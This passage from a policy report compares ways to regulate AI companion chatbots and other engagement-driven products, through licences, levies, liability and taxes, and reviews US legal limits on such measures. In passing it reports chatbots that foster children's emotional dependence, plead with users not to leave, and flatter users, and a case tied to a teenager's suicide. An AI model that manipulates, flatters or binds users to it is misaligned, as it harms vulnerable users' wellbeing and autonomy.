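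On 28 October the House of Representatives extended the bill to chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and lead a child to depend on them instead of on other people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). A chatbot must do both to be covered, so one that tells a child it loves them might fall outside the bill unless it also encouraged dependence, which is much harder to establish. Children may still use chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

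Parliament passed the law on 25 November. Companies must assess their risks in writing every year and flag major design changes, according to Smalley (2026), *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. The maximum fine is A$109.2 million (about US$72 million) or 5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. For Meta, 5 percent would come to billions. For a small company, the fixed sum would be the maximum, and US$72 million is most of what MiniMax's consumer apps earn in a year. The duty starts 12 months after the law receives royal assent, so the results can't be judged for some time. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

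China's approach is closest to a licence. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The rules would bar companies from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Companies would have to watch for signs of dependence, let users leave easily, and have a person take over when a user talks of suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. A company would have to submit a safety assessment when it launched such a service, when it made major changes, and when it reached 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users.

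| Measure | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's proposal | Company proves safety to a regulator | Reporting and recall |
| Sanders's bill | Advanced AI development pauses until federal rules exist | Permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Australia's law | No permission needed | Annual risk assessment, fines and lawsuits |
| China's draft rules | Safety assessment | New assessment after major changes or growth |

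The Chinese draft is more relevant to this report than the others because it directly covers dependence, how users exit and how long they spend. It would also have companies read users' emotions in order to protect them, which means inspecting their most private conversations. Break reminders and rules on goodbyes don't require that inspection.

### Gambling licences in Britain

Britain's licensing of gambling is the most relevant long-running example. Anyone who offers gambling to people there needs a licence from the Gambling Commission, wherever they are based. Many of the licence conditions concern design. In 2021 the Commission banned autoplay on online slot machines, required at least 2.5 seconds between spins, and stopped games from celebrating a "win" that was smaller than the stake. It also banned reverse withdrawals, which let players cancel a cash-out and gamble the money. Reverse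 withdrawals closely resemble an AI companion's plea to stay, because both target people as they try to leave.

In 2023 the Commission reported less intense play after the changes, but its own assessment was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so the evidence is modest. The government has since limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin, or £2 for adults under 25. It is hard to tell whether these measures have reduced problem gambling, partly because the official survey changed its method.

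Licensing has enforced some rules better than others. In 2023 William Hill's owner agreed to pay £19.2 million after failures that included letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without checks. The Commission said it had seriously considered suspending the licence. It decided against this, and the threat may have been enough, as Bernstein would predict. But a regulator may always be reluctant to suspend a company with millions of customers.

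Football Index shows what can happen when a product changes after approval. Its customers bought "shares" in footballers, and many treated them as investments. An independent review found that the company hadn't properly described the product when it applied for a licence in 2015, and hadn't told the Commission about later changes. The Commission was also slow to respond to warnings. When the business collapsed in March 2021, customers lost tens of millions of pounds. The licence may have added to the losses by reassuring customers.

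Since April 2025 licensed operators have also paid a statutory levy, which replaced voluntary donations. Online operators pay 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings, and most others pay less. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, with half going to treatment through the health service, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. The levy gives treatment a steady income that the industry can't withdraw if it dislikes the results. It isn't meant to change how much people gamble and is too small to do so.

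A similar levy on companion apps would raise very little. At 1.1 percent, MiniMax's consumer apps would pay about $940,000 a year. If a course of counselling cost $1,000, the money would treat 940 people, or about one in 29,000 monthly users. The research share might be more valuable, since a few hundred thousand dollars would pay for one of the trials that nobody has run yet. Feeds and general assistants earn far more, so a levy that included them could pay for treatment as well.

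### Social media licences in Malaysia

Since January 2025 Malaysia has required a licence for social media and messaging services with at least 8 million users there, nearly a quarter of the population. The government said it wanted to reduce scams, cyberbullying and sexual crimes against children. WeChat and TikTok had licences when the rule took effect. X said it had too few Malaysian users to need one, and Google raised questions about how the rule applied to YouTube.

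The government dealt with the holdouts by treating every service above the threshold as licensed from January 2026, whether or not the company had applied. This ended the argument about applications, but it also gave up the point of a licence, which is to make a company show something before it may operate. The system now resembles Australia's duty, with the regulator checking afterwards.

There is no good evidence yet that the licences reduced scams or bullying. In January 2026 the country's regulator blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. It restored access less than two weeks later, once the company had added safeguards. The episode supports recall more than licensing, because blocking worked even though the company had no chatbot licence to revoke.

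### Gaming hours in China

China has limited engagement directly by capping how long minors can play online games. From November 2019 they could play for 90 minutes on a normal day and three hours on a public holiday, but not between 10 pm and 8 am. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 pm, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, tested China's 2019 playtime rules with records of more than 7 billion hours of play. Heavy play on an account in a given week was about 1.14 times as likely after the rules began as before.

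This is strong evidence that the rules didn't reduce heavy gaming overall in the games covered, but weaker evidence about children. The records didn't include players' ages, and most players are adults, who weren't subject to the rules, so a real fall among minors might not show up in the total. The data also came from only one part of the industry, and minors may have moved from strictly policed games to others.

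The 2021 rules seem to have done more, at least according to reported figures. Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7 percent of time spent on its domestic games in September 2021, down from 6.4 percent a year earlier. But Tencent identifies minors by the identity registered to the account, so a child playing on a grandmother's account is counted as an adult. The company has used face recognition to catch this, but some children will still get around it, and it takes some privacy from everyone else.

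The main lesson for licensing chatbots is that enforcing an hourly limit requires a reliable link between accounts and people, across all the products they might use. China ties game accounts to national identity numbers, and its government is willing to use them. Most democracies would find that hard to accept for conversations with an AI companion. British gambling sites follow conditions, such as a slower spin or a clean exit, that work for every user without anyone needing to know who they are.

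### Small companies and slow approvals

A licence costs roughly the same to obtain whether a company has a thousand users or a hundred million, so it favours large companies. The best-known evidence from apps is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which estimated that Europe's privacy law led about a third of apps on Google's store to disappear and halved the rate at which new ones arrived. Proving that a product is safe is a much heavier burden than complying with a privacy law, so requiring full approval could have a larger effect. Some of the lost apps were presumably poor and little missed, but the study still estimated a substantial loss to consumers.

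Bernstein replies that without a common standard, the company that builds a safer, less absorbing product loses users to its rivals. A uniform minimum standard removes that disadvantage, but it doesn't help a small company that can't afford the trial. A staged licence would help such a company. A new companion could pass cheap automated tests and then serve up to, say, 100,000 users a month on a provisional licence, with a full trial required only above that. The thresholds in the Chinese draft work this way. The regulator could also publish its tests and run trials of common designs itself, so that ten companies using the same model wouldn't each have to pay for the same evidence.

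Delay could also harm users. American drug approval takes years, and AI companies release new models every few months. If companions relieve loneliness in the short run, as experiments suggest, a year's wait would deprive some people of that relief. Bernstein points out that a refusal is rarely final. More than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually succeed. Of 21 new drugs that received such letters in 2023, the FDA had approved 11 by the end of 2024. For a chatbot, though, a year's delay could be longer than the product's useful life. Provisional licences reduce this harm as well, because a company can start small while it gathers evidence.

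### Products that change after approval

Bernstein gives two reasons why approval at launch isn't enough. AI systems change as companies train them on new data, and companies change their business models. OpenAI added advertising to ChatGPT after the main trial of its effects on loneliness, so even a good result from that trial would be weak evidence about the product people use now. The problem is greater on Character.AI, because users constantly create new characters.

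Requiring fresh approval for every change would delay improvements too. OpenAI, for example, would have had to wait for approval before returning to its less flattering model in 2025. A licence should therefore let companies remove a harmful feature or restore an approved version immediately, and tell the regulator afterwards.

For other changes, a regulator could follow the FDA, which lets makers of AI medical devices include a plan of expected changes in their application. Changes within the plan need no new approval. A chatbot company could submit a similar plan for ordinary updates, and run automated tests on guardrails and goodbyes before each release. It would need a new trial only for changes likely to affect users' attachment or the time they spend, such as adding permanent memory, advertisements or a new reward signal based on user approval. The Football Index case suggests that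 the penalty for not reporting a change has to be severe, because the regulator may not notice the change on its own.

### Who influences the regulator

A regulator that meets the same few companies every month can come to see the industry their way, which economists call capture. Industry fees add to the risk, because an agency whose income depends on applicants may not want to discourage them. Such fees cover nearly half of the FDA's budget. Too little funding is just as dangerous. Britain's National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported in 2020 that the Gambling Commission had about £19 million a year to oversee an industry that took £11.3 billion from its customers.

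Special interests can influence a tax too. Weitzman speculated that an agency allowed to adjust prices might give in to them more quickly than a legislature setting fixed limits. But licensing is particularly vulnerable because companies that already hold a licence gain from keeping others out. They may come to support the system and ask for stricter requirements that they can afford to meet.

Three measures would make regulatory capture easier to spot, though none would prevent it. One is publishing all test results, so that outsiders can see when a company passed after a poor score. The others are letting researchers run their own tests and funding the regulator through a levy whose rate the legislature has fixed.

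### Licences as a way to control speech

A government that can refuse to license a conversational product can influence what the product says. Alongside its rules on addiction, China's draft explicitly forbids companion services from producing content that harms national security or the national honour. A company that needs approval for its safety measures also has good reason to be cautious about politics.

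Democracies have this problem too. Australia's September draft listed pornography, bullying and anything that promotes "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" as material harmful to children. Most people would want to keep much of that last category from children, but it also covers some contested views. The draft let the minister add further categories. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* objected to the power this gives politicians over lawful speech, and the American ambassador said that large fines for vaguely defined harms would push platforms into censorship. By the time the Senate committee examined the bill, it exempted some public interest, religious and health material, which helps, but someone still has to decide what qualifies.

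The better reply is to keep subject matter out of the licence as far as possible. Age checks, break reminders, disclosure that the user is talking to a machine, and an exit without pressure to stay all work the same way whether the conversation is about football or an election. Bernstein argues that the features she wants to regulate are functional rather than expressive. That is plausible for an age check but less so for flattery, which consists entirely of words. A rule on goodbyes falls between the two, because it restricts what the chatbot may say, but only after a user has said they want to leave.

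A legislature could also write the conditions itself and let the regulator only test whether companies meet them. The rules would be slower to update, and some companies would find ways around a fixed list. But for a product this close to private conversation, slower rules seem worth accepting to keep ministers from controlling the conditions.

### Lawsuits as an alternative

Liability works without prior permission, a tax rate or a regulator, because a company pays only after a court finds that it did wrong. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the state's case over risks to children on its platforms. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for harm to a young woman who had become addicted to their products as a child, and damages came to $6 million. Bernstein notes that the second verdict rested on defective design, not on what other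 users had posted, which would make it a useful precedent for chatbots. Australia's new law goes further by letting people sue AI providers directly. According to Called It, a claimant must show that the company failed in its duty and that the failure substantially contributed to the harm, and one bad conversation doesn't prove a breach. Liability suits rare and severe harms, because courts can look closely at a single death or serious injury. It does little about a million people who each lose half an hour's sleep, because none of them has enough at stake to sue. It is also slow and unpredictable. Meta earns $6 million in well under an hour, though thousands of similar claims could deter it. One large award could bankrupt a small AI companion company before anyone had told it what a safe product looks like. A licence can set that standard in advance, and a court can then decide whether the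 company met it.

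## Legal limits on taxing or licensing these products

On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court struck down the first American state tax on digital advertising, in cases brought by Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock. Maryland has appealed, and the ruling doesn't bind other states. But the industry group NetChoice is making many of the same arguments against Chicago and Illinois, and would probably make them against a tax on chatbots.

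### Why Maryland lost

Maryland taxed income from digital advertising shown in the state, but only if a company's worldwide revenue was at least $100 million. The rate rose with worldwide revenue, from 2.5 to 10 percent. By July 2026 the state had collected about $535.5 million and left it unspent because of the lawsuits over the tax, according to *All Quiet on the Digital Front* (2026), a blog post by the law firm MSLaw.

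The most important ground was the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016. It bars states and cities from taxing something sold online if they don't generally tax "similar" things sold by other means. Maryland had no statewide tax on billboards, newspaper advertisements or broadcast commercials. The act doesn't define "similar", so the court heard several days of evidence on what it means.

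In *Peacock TV, LLC v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026), experts testifying before the Maryland Tax Court disagreed about whether online advertising is similar to other advertising. Kenneth Wilbur, a marketing professor who testified for the state, pointed to online advertising's automated buying and constant feedback, and wouldn't agree that a horse was similar to a race car. Robert Palmatier, who testified for Peacock, said that a horse and cart, a Tesla and a rocket were all similar because all are transport. The court agreed with Palmatier, holding that the shared purpose of all advertising, to get people to buy or do something, mattered more than any difference in technology.

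The court conceded that the question might be close in the abstract, and an appeals court could prefer a narrower test, since almost anything sold online shares a purpose with something sold offline.

The second ground was the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that judges have drawn from Congress's power over trade between states. It prevents a state from taxing more than its fair share of a business that operates in many states, or from favouring local firms. The court compared two companies that each earn $10 million from digital advertising in Maryland. One with $100 million of worldwide revenue would owe $250,000, and one with just over $15 billion would owe $1 million, a difference that comes entirely from what they earn elsewhere. The court also found that few Maryland firms, if any, were large enough to owe the tax.

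The court held that the tax violated due process for much the same reason, because the amount owed had no rational relationship to the company's business in Maryland. These two grounds look more open to challenge than the first. California uses a non-resident's total income to set their tax rate but applies that rate only to what they earn in the state, and Maryland likewise taxed only advertising income from Maryland.

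The last ground, free speech, came up only in Peacock's case. Maryland exempted broadcasters and companies "primarily" engaged in news, so officials would have had to judge whether a company's content counted as news, a word the law didn't define. The court suggested, without deciding, that judges could remove this exemption and keep the rest of the tax.

A federal appeals court had already struck down another part of Maryland's law in August 2025. That part barred companies from passing the tax on through a separate fee or line on the bill, and the judges held that this stopped companies from telling customers about the tax. The ruling gives only limited support for challenging Illinois's ban on recovering its social media fee, because that ban restricts what a company may charge more than what it may say.

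Maryland appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026). Any one of the first three grounds is enough to defeat the tax, so Maryland has to win on all three to keep it. MSLaw expects the appeals to take years.

### Illinois, Utah and Washington

Other states' laws share some of these weaknesses. The table compares the two features that did Maryland the most damage.

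| Law | Taxes the offline equivalent? | Depends on worldwide revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland advertising tax | No | Yes, for the threshold and the rate |
| Utah advertising tax | No | Yes, for the threshold |
| Illinois advertising tax | Yes on paper, if the advertising is targeted | No |
| Washington sales tax on advertising | Mostly | No |
| Chicago social media tax | Disputed whether one exists | No |
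| Illinois social media fee | Disputed whether one exists | No |

Utah's 4.7 percent tax, due to start in January 2027, most closely resembles Maryland's. *Ad Infinitum* (Megally, Wingfield and Enriquez, 2026), a note from a law firm that advises companies on such taxes, says that the Utah and Illinois taxes both conflict directly with the Maryland ruling.

Illinois has a better defence than that suggests because, as Loeb & Loeb point out, its tax covers targeted advertising through a digital interface "or any other method of delivery". A catalogue posted to people chosen from a list of past customers could count. Illinois can argue that the tax distinguishes targeted from untargeted advertising in any medium. NetChoice can reply that nearly all the money will come from online companies, and that a billboard is similar to an online advertisement under the Maryland court's test. The tax also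 exempts news media, which exposes it to the free-speech objection.

Washington State extended its general sales tax to digital and non-digital advertising. Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026) calls this the closest thing to a model that could survive legal challenge, but warns that an exemption for out-of-home advertising, such as billboards, could create legal problems. Utah and Washington already face legal challenges, according to a lawyer in the Maryland litigation quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026).

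### Chicago and the newspaper precedent

NetChoice sued Chicago in March (NetChoice 2026). In September it filed two suits in state court against the two Illinois levies, according to Law360's *Lawsuits Challenge New Ill. Taxes On Digital Ads, Social Media*. NetChoice's main free-speech precedent is a 1983 Supreme Court case, *Minneapolis Star*. Minnesota had taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. Only eleven publishers owed the tax in 1974, and one of them paid about two-thirds of it. The Court held that a state can't single out the press for a special tax, or design one that falls on a few large publishers.

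NetChoice argues that Chicago's exemption for a platform's first 100,000 users has the same effect. The number of taxpayers is similar, since ten companies paid the tax in the first four months.

The City of Chicago responds in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026) by citing a later Supreme Court case, *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), which let Arkansas tax cable television while exempting newspapers and magazines. Under that ruling, a tax on media is suspect if it singles out the press, targets a small group of speakers or depends on what they say. Chicago argues that it hasn't singled out social media because it already taxes theatres, circuses and streaming services as amusements. It also argues that taxing a few platforms can't suppress a viewpoint when each platform carries posts from millions of people.

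The first reply is fairly strong, although the amusement tax uses a separate formula for social media. The second is weaker because the Arkansas tax applied to many cable operators, while ten companies is closer to the eleven publishers taxed in Minnesota.

In June 2026 the Chicago city council also removed an obvious target for a legal challenge by deleting the tax's exemption for news sites, retroactive to January. Two months later, a similar exemption contributed to the defeat of Maryland's tax.

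Chicago's position under the Internet Tax Freedom Act is that no offline service is similar to social media. NetChoice suggests social clubs and community centres, which seem a poor match for endless video clips. Illinois courts have ruled both ways on similar questions. In 2013 the state's highest court struck down a law that put a tax duty on retailers that used tracking codes in online advertising but not on those that used similar codes in print. In 2019 an appeal court upheld Chicago's tax on streaming, finding that streaming at home was not similar to using a jukebox or video booth.

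The city's two main defences, that scrolling is an amusement and that it has no offline equivalent, are in tension. If scrolling is an amusement like going to the cinema, then the cinema could be its offline equivalent. Chicago taxes cinema tickets at 9 percent, so the tax on a free ticket would be zero, while the company pays 50 cents a month for a free social media account. The act forbids taxing the online version at a higher rate, as well as taxing it alone.

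NetChoice's Commerce Clause argument is less convincing. NetChoice gives the example of a student who lives in both New York and Chicago. If New York copied the tax, a platform would owe 50 cents to each city in a month when she used it in both. The Supreme Court has allowed a similar charge, Michigan's $100 annual fee on trucks making deliveries within the state, even though the owner of a truck working in ten states with such a fee would pay it ten times. Illinois can defend its fee the same way, because the fee rises only with the number of users in Illinois.

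### A tax on chatbot use

A tax on companion apps would probably be easier to defend under the Internet Tax Freedom Act than a tax on digital advertising. The nearest offline equivalent of a companion app is a paid human companion or counsellor, and courts in Washington State and Arizona have held that software and human labour aren't similar for the purposes of the act, even when they do the same job. The Arizona court let the state tax payroll software even though the state hadn't taxed payroll work done by hand. The Maryland Tax Court accepted that distinction, although it fits poorly with the court's own focus on purpose.

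A state should avoid taxing only chatbots that run over the internet. A companion program that someone buys and runs at home is clearly similar to an online one, so a tax on sales of companion software should cover both, even if few people buy the offline kind.

An hourly tax on video feeds would be harder to defend because television serves much the same purpose. A special tax on advertising in ChatGPT would face the same legal problem as Maryland's tax. The act therefore leaves the most room to tax companion apps, for which the evidence of harm per hour is weakest, and the least room to tax feeds, for which it is strongest.

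The free-speech objection depends partly on whether a chatbot's replies are speech. The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in a Florida case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI. The company asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech, but she allowed the company to argue for its users' right to receive that output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

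Replies can be defended as speech because people choose to read them and the company shapes what its model produces. The argument against this is that nobody at the company means to express any particular reply. Companies that have trained a model to follow detailed written guidelines will have a stronger claim to speech protection.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to show in its feed as protected expression when the platform applies its own standards. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers a feed that only responds to what users do. The IRL Act's test for personalised ranking could therefore be challenged in court.

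If chatbot replies are speech, it matters a great deal whether a tax depends on what they say. A charge per minute applies regardless of content, but a higher rate on romantic conversations depends on it, and so, less obviously, does a rate that rises when an app pressures users to stay. The state could defend the rate based on pressure as a rule on a sales tactic, like a rule against making subscriptions hard to cancel, but it would still have to read the replies to set the tax.

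A corrective tax is also harder to defend than one meant to raise money. Chicago can tell the court that it taxes social media for revenue, the purpose stated in its ordinance. A government that imposes a corrective tax on chatbots has to admit that it wants people to use them less, and judges are wary of that aim when the activity is speech. Its case would be stronger if it relied on lost sleep and time users did not want to spend, rather than on the value of the conversations.

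### Licences as prior restraint

American courts accept very few prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens or make it depend on an official's permission. The Supreme Court allowed film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to block a film and carried the burden of proof. Bernstein's proposal for AI companions would instead require the company to prove safety, perhaps over months, before anyone could use the product. If chatbot output is protected speech, that requirement looks very vulnerable. If it isn't, the licence is more like drug approval.

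Courts have upheld other licences. The Supreme Court allowed extra control over licensed broadcasters because radio frequencies are scarce, but in 1997 it refused to extend that reasoning to the internet. In 2002 it upheld Chicago's permits for large events in parks because officials applied clear criteria unrelated to the event's message.

A chatbot licence could be modelled on the park permits. The law would keep subject matter out of the conditions, set a deadline for a decision, and let a refused company appeal at once. Age checks are probably the legally safest condition for sexual content, since in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. Ordering a company to repair a feature is also legally safer than suspending the whole app, because a suspension would also stop harmless conversations.

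Fees for such a licence might fall outside the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which doesn't count a charge for a specific privilege or service as a tax. A fee that pays for inspections fits that description better than one that fills a budget gap. Megally and colleagues note that some states already call their levies fees, and that no court has ruled on whether this exempts them from the Act.

### Taxing all advertising, or acting through Congress

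The Maryland Tax Court said it might have reached a different conclusion if Maryland had put a similar tax on other advertising, and that a uniform sales tax on all advertising could have helped. Hawaii and New Mexico already come close to this with general taxes on most business receipts, including those from most advertising, online or offline.

This design is legally safer but does little to correct the harm. At Hawaii's 4 percent rate, a feed that earns 8 cents per hour of viewing would owe about a third of a cent for that hour. A billboard company would pay the same rate, although billboards don't keep people up at night. The design suits a government that mainly wants revenue from advertising.

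The Internet Tax Freedom Act and the dormant Commerce Clause restrict states and cities but not Congress, so a federal tax could single out online products and base its rates on worldwide revenue. The First Amendment would still apply. Congress could also amend the act to let states tax engagement-driven products, which would remove the strongest objection to those taxes without creating a federal one.

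Congress could also limit the states' power to tax or license these products. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The ban covered taxes and fees unless they treated AI the same as other systems that do comparable things, so it would probably have blocked a special tax on chatbots. The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

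President Trump tried another route in a December 2025 executive order. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and asked for a proposal for Congress to override state rules. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. This one was aimed at regulation, so a licence is a more obvious target than a tax. Under the order, the proposed federal law should leave child-safety rules alone. For a state planning a chatbot tax, the important detail in any future override is whether it mentions taxes, as the House version did.

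### Trade threats against other countries

European courts have been more tolerant of taxes like Maryland's. Hungary taxed advertising income at rates that rose steeply with a company's size, and in 2021 the EU's highest court rejected the European Commission's claim that this was illegal aid to smaller firms. A year earlier the same court had accepted Hungarian taxes on telecoms and retail sales whose top rates fell mainly on foreign-owned companies.

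These governments instead face pressure from the United States, which says that digital services taxes discriminate against its companies. A 1974 trade law lets the US government impose tariffs in response after an investigation. When France introduced its tax in 2019, the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on $2.4 billion of French goods, including wine and cheese. The United States later suspended its tariff plans, and France still has the tax.

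Canada dropped its digital services tax on 29 June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it and just before the first payments were due. Canada's parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, which is small beside the country's exports to the United States. Britain kept its own digital services tax when it made a trade deal with the United States that year. The threats therefore seem to work best on countries that depend heavily on American buyers.

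A foreign tax on feeds or assistants would fall largely on Meta, Google and OpenAI and invite the same response. A tax on companion apps would be harder to portray as an attack on American business, particularly without a high revenue threshold, because it would also reach China's MiniMax. But companion apps earn so little that tariffs on even a modest share of a country's exports could cost the country more than the tax would raise.
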